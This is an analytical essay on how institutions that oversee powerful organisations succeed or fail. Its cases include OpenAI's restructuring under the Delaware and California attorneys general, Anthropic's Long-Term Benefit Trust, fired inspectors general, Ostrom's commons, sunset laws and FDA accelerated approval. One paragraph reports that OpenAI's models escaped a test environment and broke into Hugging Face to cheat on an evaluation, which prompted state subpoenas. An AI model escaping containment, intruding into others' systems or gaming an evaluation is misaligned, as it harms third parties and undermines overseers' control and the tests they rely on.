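In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company converted to a more ordinary for-profit structure within two years. It planned for the nonprofit to give up control. That brought in Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit under state law. In OpenAI's case the beneficiaries are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

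In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned the plan. After talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general, its chairman, Bret Taylor, said that the nonprofit would keep control. Engadget's *OpenAI's new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions* called the reversal dramatic. Neither attorney general had sued. The old board had needed hundreds of people to accept its decision, but Jennings and Bonta only had to withhold the assurance OpenAI wanted, that they would not object. OpenAI also had a deadline from its investors, and its employees could not force the attorneys general out by threatening to resign. In the formula, *s* was high and *c* was low.

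The attorneys general gave their assurance in October 2025, subject to conditions. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of its shares. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI promised:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them, for as long as it holds a special class of share known as Class N.
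- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and see its papers. Within a year, at least one more of the foundation's directors must also serve on the foundation's board alone.
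- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission, a change of control or a reduction in the rights of the Class N shares.

These are substantial powers, and a court in San Francisco can settle disputes about them. But the attorney general relied "solely" on information that OpenAI had supplied and declared accurate. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duty to the mission, and the company's own compliance officer helps provide it. The notice period also looks short. Jennings needed more than a year to review the first restructuring, and Bonta would have three weeks to decide whether to fight the next one, starting once OpenAI has supplied all the material facts.

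The foundation has to reimburse California's reasonable costs when the attorney general reviews one of these changes, including the fees of outside experts. This probably doesn't make the attorney general dependent on the foundation, because the attorney general chooses the experts. In Gujarat, the plants' payments to auditors were a problem because the plants also chose the auditors. The reimbursement makes it cheaper for the attorney general to act.

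### Where OpenAI stands now

Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment that campaigners published a year after the agreement. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for the extra director. The campaigners also point to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman and two other leading figures at OpenAI, one of them a director, held shares.

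The foundation's wealth creates another conflict. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) takes that figure from a New York Times report. If nearly all of that wealth is OpenAI stock, a halted release that took 10% off the company's value would cost the foundation almost $17 billion that it could otherwise have given away. The directors would have to put the safety of one model ahead of that giving. The foundation could reduce this conflict by selling its 26% stake and moving the money elsewhere. It would still control the company's board through its Class N share, as Bracy (2026) notes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

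Critics also accuse OpenAI of dropping safety from its mission. The Conversation reports that the word "safely" disappeared from the mission statement in the nonprofit's tax filing for 2024. But the legally binding mission is in the certificate of incorporation. The memorandum keeps that mission in force, and Delaware's announcement describes it as including the safe development of AI. When an institution has two versions of its goal, its critics and defenders can each cite the version that supports their case.

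The attorneys general have used their powers again since then. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation. California opened a formal investigation in September and had served a subpoena by early October (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Baker reported in November that Delaware had served one too (*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). A subpoena partly fixes the weakness in the memorandum, because the attorney general no longer has to rely on what the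 company volunteers.

No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose. Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave it $38 million, sued in 2024 for breach of charitable trust and other wrongs. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2026), the judge dismissed the claims he made on the nonprofit's behalf because he lacked standing. His own claims went to trial. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. Musk's lawyer promised an appeal, but the judge still has to resolve his competition claims. A later Chinese-language analysis, Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, reports that Musk had asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal early,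 but had not yet received one or filed an appeal.

| Power on paper | What happened in use |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit's board can dismiss the chief executive | Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left |
| Attorneys general can oppose a restructuring | OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control |
| A donor can sue over a broken charitable purpose | The claim failed because it was late |
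| Attorneys general can demand documents | Both have done so, and their inquiries are recent |
| The safety committee can halt a release | The memorandum does not require OpenAI to disclose any use of this power |

The power that worked best belonged to people outside OpenAI, whose budgets and jobs did not depend on the company, at a time when it needed their cooperation. OpenAI no longer needs that cooperation, so an attorney general now has to start a dispute with the company to enforce the conditions.

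### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to design an overseer without a financial motive. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and share its purpose, the responsible development of AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees elect new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Fellow trustees also decide on reappointments, so the short term does not make trustees depend on the company to keep their seats. Christiano was one of the original five, so he has helped to oversee both companies. If both keep recruiting from the same small circle of experts, their overseers may share blind spots.

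The trust's main power is to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, which it does through a special class of stock. The number of directors it chose grew over time, and they became a majority of the board when the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan was appointed. The trust also receives notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers, and formally required regular briefings for the trustees.

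Nothing Anthropic has published gives the trust the power to veto a product or stop a release. The trustees can only replace directors and hope that the new ones act differently.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stake in the company | About 26% of the shares | None |
| Power over the company's board | Appoints and removes all directors | Appoints and removes a majority |
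| Power to stop a release | Yes, through its safety committee | None published |
| Who can override it | Nobody inside the company while it keeps its Class N shares | A large enough majority of stockholders |

The trust's most obvious weakness, shown in the last row, is that stockholders can override it even though it may have to oppose their interests. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which the trust's designers wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes three ways to amend the arrangement. Two need the trustees' consent. The third needs only a supermajority of stockholders, and the designers call it a failsafe that protects stockholders against the trustees. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic's reason for the failsafe is that the structure is an experiment and could go wrong. That is fair, since trustees whom nobody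 could remove could also drift.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on AI Lab Watch, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, and had not published details such as how large a majority stockholders would need to overrule it. The post was written before the trust had chosen most of the board, so its title now looks too strong. But it also argues that, after what happened at OpenAI, nobody should assume that real power inside an AI company matches the documents, and that warning has held up better.

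The overseer's formula gives mixed results for the trust. The trustees have no shares to lose, which lowers *c*, and since April they have had a right to better information. It is less clear that they would succeed. If the directors whom the trust appointed dismissed a popular chief executive, Anthropic's staff and investors could respond much as OpenAI's did, and the investors could also use the failsafe.

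A power can have an effect even if no one uses it. Managers who know that the trustees could replace the board may avoid giving them a reason to do so. From outside, this looks the same as a trust that has no effect. Outsiders could tell the two apart more easily if the trustees published what they had asked for and how Anthropic had responded.

### When someone removes the corrector

American inspectors general look for fraud, waste and abuse in the federal agencies where they work, but they cannot order an agency to change, and the president can remove them. After President Donald Trump fired several during his first term, citing little more than a loss of confidence, Congress changed the law in 2022. The new law required presidents to give Congress 30 days' notice of a removal and, in the words of a judge quoted by Law & Crime, "detailed and case-specific reasons".

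On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump fired 17 inspectors general. AccessWDUN (2025) reported that the firings covered all but two of the cabinet agencies' inspectors, and that each received the same two-sentence email attributing the decision to "changing priorities". Congress had received no notice. The agencies cut off the inspectors' access to computers and buildings. The fired inspectors included Michael Missal of the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose office had exposed the false waiting times in Phoenix eleven years earlier.

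Eight of the inspectors sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, Judge Ana Reyes refused emergency relief in February 2025, and while the case went on, the president nominated replacements for several of the posts and Senate committees began to advance the nominees. In September she ruled that Trump had almost certainly broken the law. FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General* quotes her as calling the violation "obvious" and the arguments for reinstatement "compelling". She still refused to reinstate anyone, because the president could have given notice and fired them again 30 days later, and she held that losing 30 days of work was not the "irreparable harm" that an injunction requires.

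The law had made removing an inspector slower and more embarrassing, but it set no penalty for skipping the procedure. A president who ignored the rule got roughly the same result as if he had followed it, a month sooner. The government might still have to pay the removed inspectors back pay, but that would not restore an independent inspector to any agency.

Reyes put off the remaining questions until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, about the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member. On 29 June 2026 the court ruled six to three that Congress could not limit the president to firing commissioners for cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the decision to let the president fire members of dozens of similar agencies at will, though the court upheld the protection of Federal Reserve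 governors the same day. The inspectors' law only required the president to state the reasons for firing them and wait, and never restricted what those reasons could be, so *Slaughter* doesn't plainly settle whether that requirement is valid.

Somebody has to be able to correct officials who wield public power, and the majority in *Slaughter* thought the constitution gave that job to the president, who answers to voters. On that view, nobody corrects an official whom the president cannot remove. This is a serious argument, but it is weaker for inspectors general, whose job includes investigating the president's own appointees.

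### Who corrects the corrector?

Every overseer in these cases could itself go wrong, so each seems to need another overseer, without end. *Incomplete Designs* (Reich, 2016) describes how this undermines reforms in practice. People who want an institution to decide better usually give it a new rule or procedure. Whoever then interprets the rule, fills in its details and applies it is often no more reliable than the institution was. For example, a treaty requires American authorities to protect the rights of foreigners they arrest. Much of this work falls to state and local governments, which have often neglected it. Their lack of interest in foreigners was one of the reasons for having the treaty.

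OpenAI's conditions have a gap of this kind. The company's directors must ignore profit when an issue concerns safety and security, but somebody has to decide whether it does. For example, a chatbot that flatters lonely users could be classified as a safety issue or as a matter of product design. The same directors will initially make that decision, and profit may influence it even if they ignore profit afterwards. Reich recommends that designers expect these further decisions and think about who will make them.

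*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), by the economist David Rahman, proposes a way to keep a monitor honest. An employer occasionally and secretly asks a worker to break a rule, and pays the monitor for catching the violation, so the monitor can't collect the money without looking. Planting known errors to test auditors works the same way. The scheme shows that one monitor can sometimes be enough, but it assumes that the employer wants the truth, and in a drifting institution that is often in doubt.

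**Mutual checks.** If overseers check one another, none of them has to go unchecked. For example, a legislature may be able to impeach a president, a president to veto laws, and courts to overrule both. James Madison defended the American constitution in these terms in 1788, writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". But the overseers may prefer to cooperate. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that Congress checks presidents mainly when the other party controls it. In 2025 one party held the presidency and both houses, and the Senate went on considering replacements for the inspectors while their lawsuit was pending. Checks are more likely to survive such periods if inaction is enough to trigger them. The Congressional Research Service mentions quorum rules, which prevent an agency from acting when too many of its seats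 are empty, so a president who fires its members may also lose the use of the agency.

**Courts.** Judges are harder to capture than most overseers because they don't need the goodwill of the parties, and federal judges in America hold office for life. But a judge cannot open a case. Someone with a right to sue has to bring it in time and ask for something the court can grant. Musk's claims on the nonprofit's behalf failed for lack of standing, and his own failed because they were late. The inspectors had standing and sued within three weeks, but they had no useful remedy under the law. None of these obstacles depended on whether the defendants had behaved well. An institution that relies on courts should settle in advance who may sue and what the court may order.

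**Elections.** Voters can end the regress because there are too many of them to bribe or dismiss. The attorneys general of Delaware and California are both elected, which helps explain why they could risk a dispute with a powerful company. But voters judge an official's whole record at once, every few years, and seldom know much about one decision. They can also push an overseer in the wrong direction. Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon found in 2004 that judges in Pennsylvania gave longer sentences as their next election approached, though the crimes were presumably no more serious. The electorate may also be much smaller than the group an official represents. Jennings represents all of humanity in her dealings with OpenAI, but she answers only to the voters of Delaware, which has about a million people.

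### Ostrom's graduated sanctions

When people share a resource, each user gains by taking a little too much, but the resource collapses if everyone does. *Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, compares communities that had solved this problem among themselves. They shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals, and some had lasted for centuries without private ownership or state control.

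In many of the lasting systems, people could monitor each other with almost no effort. Where farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the next farmer in line is already waiting and will notice if the current turn runs over. In the Swiss village of Törbel, an official who caught someone putting too many cows on the common pasture could keep half of the fine. Elsewhere, guards answered to the users, who could see whether the guards were doing their job. The people who watched would also suffer if the watching failed, so these systems did not need an unusually virtuous overseer above them.

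Penalties usually started small and rose if the offender persisted. A first offence might bring a modest fine or just the embarrassment of being caught. Ostrom thought that a small penalty reminded people of the rule and reassured everyone else that cheats were punished. A large penalty could antagonise a neighbour who had broken the rule only because of a bad year.

Graduated sanctions also make it worthwhile for an overseer to act on weaker evidence. In the earlier example, a drastic step with *s* at 0.5 and a cost of 60 is never worth taking, since it can achieve at most 50. A formal warning with a cost of 2 and a one in ten chance of correcting the problem is worth giving once *p* passes 20%, because 2 / (100 × 0.1) = 0.2. If the offender ignores the warning, that raises *p* and strengthens the case for the next step. OpenAI's old board could have demanded better information or commissioned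 an inquiry before deciding whether to tolerate its chief executive or remove him, but it had no agreed ladder of responses to make such a step look routine. The powers that Anthropic's trust gained in April 2026 are useful partly because requesting an outside review is a much smaller step than replacing a director.

Ostrom condensed her findings into eight design principles. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás tested them using 91 studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010). They concluded that the evidence supported the principles well, but split three of the principles in two because each half could succeed or fail separately.

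| Ostrom's principle | Change by Cox and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Split into who may use the resource and where the resource ends |
| Rules that suit the place and share burdens fairly | Split into fit with local conditions and a fair balance of costs and benefits |
| People affected by the rules can help to change them | None |
| Monitoring by the users or by people who answer to them | Split into monitoring the users and monitoring the resource |
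| Graduated sanctions | None |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | None |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | None |
| In larger systems, several layers of organisation | None |

A village can check that every boat obeys its quota while the fish disappear for some other reason. Compliance inspectors in other fields miss the same kind of problem when they check whether people follow the rules but not whether the rules achieve their goal.

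The support has limits because most of the 91 studies describe particular communities, and researchers may prefer to write about striking successes and failures. Communities that get on well may also find it easier to adopt the principles and to protect the resource. Cox and colleagues recommend treating the principles as factors that improve the odds of success. They also discuss critics who think the list omits outside influences such as markets, and others who doubt that it applies to anything much larger than a village. Jacopo Baggio and colleagues later compared 69 cases and found that the importance of each principle varied by setting. Monitoring, for instance, mattered more for forests and irrigation water, which stay in place, than for fish that move around.

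Ostrom's farmers could see one another's fields, and each lost water when a neighbour cheated. The comparison with AI companies is weaker because most people who would suffer from a dangerous AI system cannot see inside the company that builds it and have no seat on its board. Rival companies are more like the farmers, since one firm's disaster could bring regulation or worse on all of them, and they have the expertise to recognise a rigged safety test. But they also compete for customers and have trade secrets to protect, so each would have reason to exaggerate the others' faults and hide its own.

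## Corrections that happen unless someone stops them

A board, a court or a farmer waiting by a canal has to act to correct an institution, and doing nothing is usually easier. Under some arrangements, the correction happens unless someone acts to stop it. If the law behind an agency expires on a fixed date, the agency's supporters have to find the votes to keep it, while anyone who thinks it has outlived its purpose can wait.

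The same inertia can kill a useful agency, so expiry isn't always the better default. Let *d* be the share of agencies that ought to end, *K* the harm from keeping one of those, *L* the harm from losing a useful one, and *m* the chance that legislators never get round to acting on an agency. Suppose also that they choose correctly whenever they do act. The average harm per agency is then:

Under ordinary law: m × d × K

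Under expiry: m × (1 − d) × L

If *m* is the same in both cases, expiry does less harm only when d × K is greater than (1 − d) × L. For example, if one agency in ten ought to end, expiry does less harm only when keeping a useless agency is more than nine times as harmful as losing a useful one.

But a deadline should also lower *m*, the share of agencies that legislators overlook. Suppose that 10 out of 100 agencies are useless and that legislators with no deadline overlook half of them all. Five useless agencies survive. If a deadline cuts *m* to 2%, about two useful agencies lapse by accident and no useless one survives through neglect. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals* calls the threat of termination an "action-forcing mechanism", and getting legislators to act probably matters more than the terminations themselves.

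Expiry is easy to confuse with three related devices, which differ in what happens if everyone stays idle.

| Device | What sets it off | Result if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | A date | The rule or body ends |
| Scheduled review | A date | Someone writes a report, and nothing else changes |
| Automatic trigger | An event or measurement | The agreed consequence follows |
| Reversible arrangement | A decision to change course | Nothing changes, but changing later stays cheap |

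American stock exchanges have an automatic trigger that halts trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, so nobody has to decide whether investors are panicking. The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in 2026 was also a trigger, but the company itself had to declare that a model had set it off. Making a decision easy to reverse is a more modest safeguard. A city that closes a street with planters can reopen it in a morning, but if it has dug up the road, it has a reason to defend its decision.

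### Sunset review in Texas

Colorado passed the first American law of this kind in 1976, and 36 states had some version by 1982. People call them sunset laws. Texas adopted one in 1977 and still uses it heavily. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public runs the reviews, and the leaders of the two legislative chambers appoint its members. An agency's turn usually comes every 12 years. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the steps:

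1. The agency evaluates itself, and the commission posts the result online.
2. The commission's staff study the agency, take confidential comments from the public, and publish a report with recommendations.
3. The commission holds a public hearing and later votes on what to recommend.
4. Legislators debate a bill to continue the agency, which they can amend like any other, and the governor can veto it.
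5. If no bill becomes law, the state abolishes the agency, which may take up to a year to wind down.

In a Texas sunset review, reviewers first ask whether the state still needs an agency at all, and then how well the agency has achieved its mission. An ordinary audit, by contrast, checks whether the agency obeys the law and accounts for its money. If the agency is a regulator, sunset reviewers must also ask whether its performance measures fit its goals. The law exempts most courts and universities from review, and a few bodies, such as river authorities, are reviewed but don't face abolition.

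| Outcome of 603 Texas reviews since 1977 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Abolished | 42 | 7% |
| Merged | 54 | 9% |
| Continued (the remainder) | 507 | 84% |

Even when a legislature abolishes an agency, the agency's program can continue under another one. In 2025 the Texas legislature abolished the state's Lottery Commission by declining to pass its sunset bill, after reviewers had found the commission passive and without a clear vision. A separate law moved the lottery to the state's licensing department, with another review due in 2028–29.

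Most of the correction seems to happen in agencies that survive. Since 2001, the legislature has passed 80% of the commission's recommended changes to the law. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) looked at an admittedly unscientific sample of 15 reviews from several states. Seven led to renewal with significant changes, five to renewal without significant changes, and two to abolition. Legislators deferred the remaining one.

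### What the studies found

Baugus and Bose counted 505 reviews in 11 states. The reviews ended 104 boards or laws, 79 of them in Ohio, which reviews many small and temporary committees. In the other ten states, about 11% of reviews ended a board or law.

It is harder to say whether the states gained anything. Texas's commission says it has saved or raised $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on it. But Baugus and Bose cite a 2009 dissertation by Jonathan Waller, who found that states with sunset laws spent only slightly less than other states, a difference that could have been due to chance. Both findings may be right, because Texas's reported gains average less than $30 million a year, which would be too small to detect in a large state's total spending. Baugus and Bose suggest another explanation, that badly run states were more likely to pass sunset laws and then caught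 up with the rest.

Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt found a much larger effect in 2025. Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, puts the average rise in economic output per person at about 27% within ten years of a state adopting a sunset law. That is hard to believe of a procedure that mostly reviews licensing boards and small agencies, and the estimate shrinks considerably when they exclude states without a good comparison. Their finding that the gains tapered off after about five years is more plausible. Early reviews may have cleared out the worst agencies, and the others may then have learned how to survive.

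The Texas figures fit that pattern. A Nevada study that Baugus and Bose cite put Texas's savings at $784 million by 2009. If the two totals are comparable, Texas has saved only a little over $300 million in the 16 years since.

Sobel and Dove (2016), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, compared ways of reviewing regulations in all fifty states and found that sunset provisions reduced regulation the most. This is good evidence that sunset provisions have an effect, but it doesn't show that they correct drift, because a state can also reduce regulation by losing rules that worked. Spending, output and the number of rules are proxies that don't measure whether the surviving agencies moved closer to their goals.

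### Drugs that stay on sale unless someone withdraws them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the opposite default for some medicines. Since 1992, its accelerated approval programme has allowed it to approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict that patients will live longer or feel better. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check the prediction, but the drug stays on sale if the trial is late.

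A company with a doubtful drug can therefore earn money from delay. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a study of 102 cancer approvals that the FDA later made permanent, found that trials of the most beneficial drugs tended to finish soonest. The researchers conclude that patients and doctors should treat a late trial as a warning. But lateness isn't always the company's fault, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor have little reason to join a trial where they might get a placebo.

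*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), counted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021. Trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four of the 35 had trials that were between five and nearly 12 years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs with overdue trials. Another study, reported by HCPLive, found that 54 of the 100 trials completed or due before September 2021 were late.

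The FDA has a reasonable defence. Citeline's *US FDA Argues Very Few Accelerated Approvals Remain On Market Without Confirmation* reports the agency's figure that only 6% of products given accelerated approval at least a decade ago are still on sale without confirmation. These include antibiotics for inhaled anthrax, which nobody can test until there is an outbreak. *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, from Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that supports the programme, followed 344 approvals up to the end of 2024. By then the FDA had confirmed 189, another 45 had left the market, and 110 were still waiting for confirmation, most of them less than five years old.

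These numbers help us judge whether accelerated approvals should simply expire. About 19% of the 234 settled cases ended in withdrawal, so *d* is roughly 0.19. With *m* unchanged, expiry would be better only if leaving a useless drug on sale did more than four times as much harm as removing a useful one. That is probably not the case for a fatal disease with no other treatment. The true *d* may be higher, since confirmation doesn't always prove benefit. For example, the FDA gave full approval to Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, for some patients even though its trial had missed the main target.

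Withdrawing an accelerated approval used to be slow if the company objected. Companies have contested withdrawal only three times, according to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026). Withdrawal took 11 months for Avastin as a breast cancer treatment and 30 months for Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth.

In December 2022 Congress passed a reform that let the FDA demand that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, required companies to report progress every 180 days instead of every year, and sped up the withdrawal process. Withdrawal in the next contested case, the cancer drug Pepaxto, took seven months. The FDA has also withdrawn 25 cancer approvals since 2021, compared with six between 1999 and 2021. It had begun this push before the reform, so the new law can't account for all of the increase.

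The reform put more pressure on companies while they are seeking approval, but approvals still continue unless the FDA withdraws them. Sarepta still sells Exondys 51, which the FDA approved in 2016 for the same muscle-wasting disease, although the company missed its deadline for confirmatory evidence. In the European Union, conditional approvals last only one year, and the company has to apply for each renewal. This gives the company a regular reason to explain delays, and patients don't automatically lose the drug when a trial runs late.

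### How defaults fail

Renewal can become a formality whether it happens every year or every 12 years. In Baugus and Bose's sample, Alaska renewed all 17 of the bodies it reviewed and Connecticut all 12. All 29 may have deserved it, but a legislature that renewed everything without reading the reports would have the same record. Quandt recommends forbidding automatic extensions, requiring a vote for each renewal, and concentrating effort on a few intensive reviews at a time. Tennessee applies a strict form of automatic expiry to regulations, which lapse within a year unless the legislature renews them, according to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*. At least one state ended automatic expiry in 1992, according to the Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*, so its legislators now have to pass a bill to close an agency.

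The drawback of making renewal harder is that whoever can block it can demand something in return. In 2017 Dan Patrick, who presides over the Texas Senate, held up a bill to renew the state's medical board and several other agencies because he wanted a special session on property taxes and on which public toilets transgender people could use. He got the session, and the legislature renewed the agencies during it. The threat worked because nobody had suggested that Texas should stop licensing doctors. Lobbyists can use the same leverage. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which wants smaller government, complains that special interests have used sunset bills to expand government, and it would repeal what it calls their "must pass" provision.

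Baugus and Bose think bargaining is a large part of the purpose. They say expiry lets a legislature make a credible threat against agencies that would otherwise answer mainly to the governor. That may be healthy when legislators use the threat to correct the agency itself, but the dispute over toilets had nothing to do with the medical board. One remedy is to let a body continue on its existing terms for a short, fixed period if legislators can't agree. Legislators who block renewal to win something unrelated then gain less, but so do those who block it because of honest criticisms of the body. The extension also has to be hard to repeat, or it becomes routine renewal again.

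Useful agencies can also be abolished when nobody wants them to be. In 2019 both chambers of the Texas legislature voted to keep regulating plumbers, but they passed different bills and failed to reconcile them in the final days of the session, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission. The plumbing board and the plumbing law were due to expire on 1 September. Texas legislators normally pass a "safety net bill" each session to keep agencies whose own bills have failed, but the Texas Tribune's *Texas plumbing board and laws abolished after legislative strife* (2019) reported that it didn't keep the plumbing board. Something similar had happened to the dental board in 1993, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram.

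Governor Greg Abbott kept the board open by using his power to suspend rules that would hinder the response to a disaster, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Takes Action To Extend Texas State Board Of Plumbing Examiners*. He cited the rebuilding after Hurricane Harvey, which had struck almost two years earlier. The board faces its next review in 2033. But a governor who can save a good agency this way might save a bad one too. A longer wind-down would have been a better remedy, because Texas allows up to one year and its legislature normally meets every two, so an agency that lapses by accident can be gone before legislators return to fix the mistake.

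Triggers fail differently, because someone usually has to declare that the condition is met. *Is 20+ years too long for a confirmatory trial?* (Serebrov, 2023) describes two lymphoma drugs, Folotyn and Beleodaq, whose confirmatory results were due in 2030, more than two decades after Folotyn's approval. A delay that long was a strong case for withdrawal, yet the FDA told its advisers at the start of a meeting that withdrawal was not an option, given the other treatments available (Serebrov, *US FDA*, 2023). That may have been right for the patients, but it also showed other companies that their confirmatory results could be very late if the drug was needed enough.

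The stock exchanges avoid this problem because anyone can see whether an index has fallen 7%, and because a 15-minute halt is mild enough that few people will fight it. A drug regulator could also use milder penalties for a late trial, such as a lower price or a warning on the label, that leave the medicine on the market. A simple numerical trigger would be harder to copy, since people may try to game it. If the decision does need judgement, it should at least be made by someone who will not bear the consequences.

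### An organisation in a tent

Sunset reviews and triggers are designed for institutions that stay the same until something forces them to change. In *Camping on Seesaws*, Hedberg, Nystrom and Starbuck (1976) argued that an organisation's own members should instead keep redesigning it in small steps, with outside experts only helping. They compared such an organisation to a tent, and the usual one to an elegant, rigid palace built on moving ground. They thought scheduled reviews didn't help much, because planning a new structure, dismantling the old one and building the replacement takes so long that the designers have to forecast what the world will be like when they finish.

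Their advice is six sayings, each recommending a minimal amount of something that organisations usually try to maximise. By "minimal" they mean just enough to function.

| Saying | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Cooperation requires minimal consensus | Agree enough to work together, and keep some dissent to expose bad assumptions |
| Satisfaction rests upon minimal contentment | People should be happy enough to stay and experiment, but unhappy enough to complain early |
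| Wealth arises from minimal affluence | Keep a small reserve for experiments, since a large one hides mistakes |
| Goals merit minimal faith | Make plans, but be ready to replace them |
| Improvement depends on minimal consistency | Change a little all the time to avoid a revolution later |
| Wisdom demands minimal rationality | Don't trust a neat model or an efficient answer to the wrong question |

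Hedberg and colleagues drew mainly on case studies of organisations that had not noticed their surroundings changing. When trouble came, managers treated it as temporary. They centralised control, cut research and training, and sold equipment, which improved the accounts but left the organisation less able to adapt. By the time they accepted that the change was permanent, only a revolution could save the organisation, and few organisations survived one. Hedberg and colleagues also cite a study of 21 companies in which financial results correlated with informal communication and varied information, but not with agreed objectives or formal planning.

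Hedberg and colleagues admit that in flexible organisations, people who keep changing jobs make naive mistakes, constant experiments undo work that was going well, and small steps delay large improvements. They assert that the benefit of avoiding revolutions outweighs these drawbacks, but their cases can't establish this, because the failures they studied don't show how many rigid organisations did well.

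Hedberg and colleagues wanted organisations to stay viable, but an organisation can do that by abandoning its purpose, as Michels thought the socialist parties had. Small steps also make drift hard to see, as they did with the shuttle's O-rings. The tent therefore seems a good model for an organisation's methods but not for its reference goal. A charity might let its staff redesign its clinics every month, provided that someone regularly compares the clinics with the charity's original purpose and not just with last month's clinics.

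### Temporary rules for the AI transition

In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes using expiry on a much larger scale, with major new laws and institutions written to end after, for example, 20 years unless someone reauthorises them. He finds this especially compelling for decisions that people don't yet know enough to make well, such as what rights to give AI systems and who may use resources in space. It might also suit a national or international project to build artificial general intelligence. He worries that advanced AI could make commitments binding indefinitely, so an early mistake might never come up for correction. He presents the idea as one of many that he has not examined deeply.

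MacAskill's best evidence is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began in 1964 under interim agreements. Talks on definitive agreements opened in 1969, and those agreements took effect in 1973. He says the temporary terms helped bring in other countries alongside the United States. That makes sense, since a country that dislikes its share gives up less by signing for a few years than by signing permanently.

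Intelsat also faced an easier situation than the proposal would. Its interim terms stayed in force while the members negotiated, so the satellites kept working and nobody could threaten to let the organisation lapse. This was closer to a scheduled renegotiation than to a Texas sunset. It also helped that power had become more evenly spread. The American member started with about 61% of the votes, and the definitive agreements capped any member at 40%, because by then other countries had more to offer. In an AI project, power could instead become more concentrated. If the leading country or company gains a large advantage before the expiry date, it can let the old terms lapse and dictate the new ones. Its partners would then have done better with a permanent agreement signed when they were still strong.

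A 20-year term could be far too long if AI speeds everything up, so MacAskill suggests that a law might instead expire after the world has done a certain amount of computation. Suppose the limit is 20 times the computation done in the first year. If the annual amount doubles each year, the first four years use 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 of the 20 units, and the law expires during the fifth. The faster computation grows, the sooner the review comes. But somebody has to measure the computation, and the companies and governments that own the chips could hide some of it to postpone the date, or run more to bring it forward.

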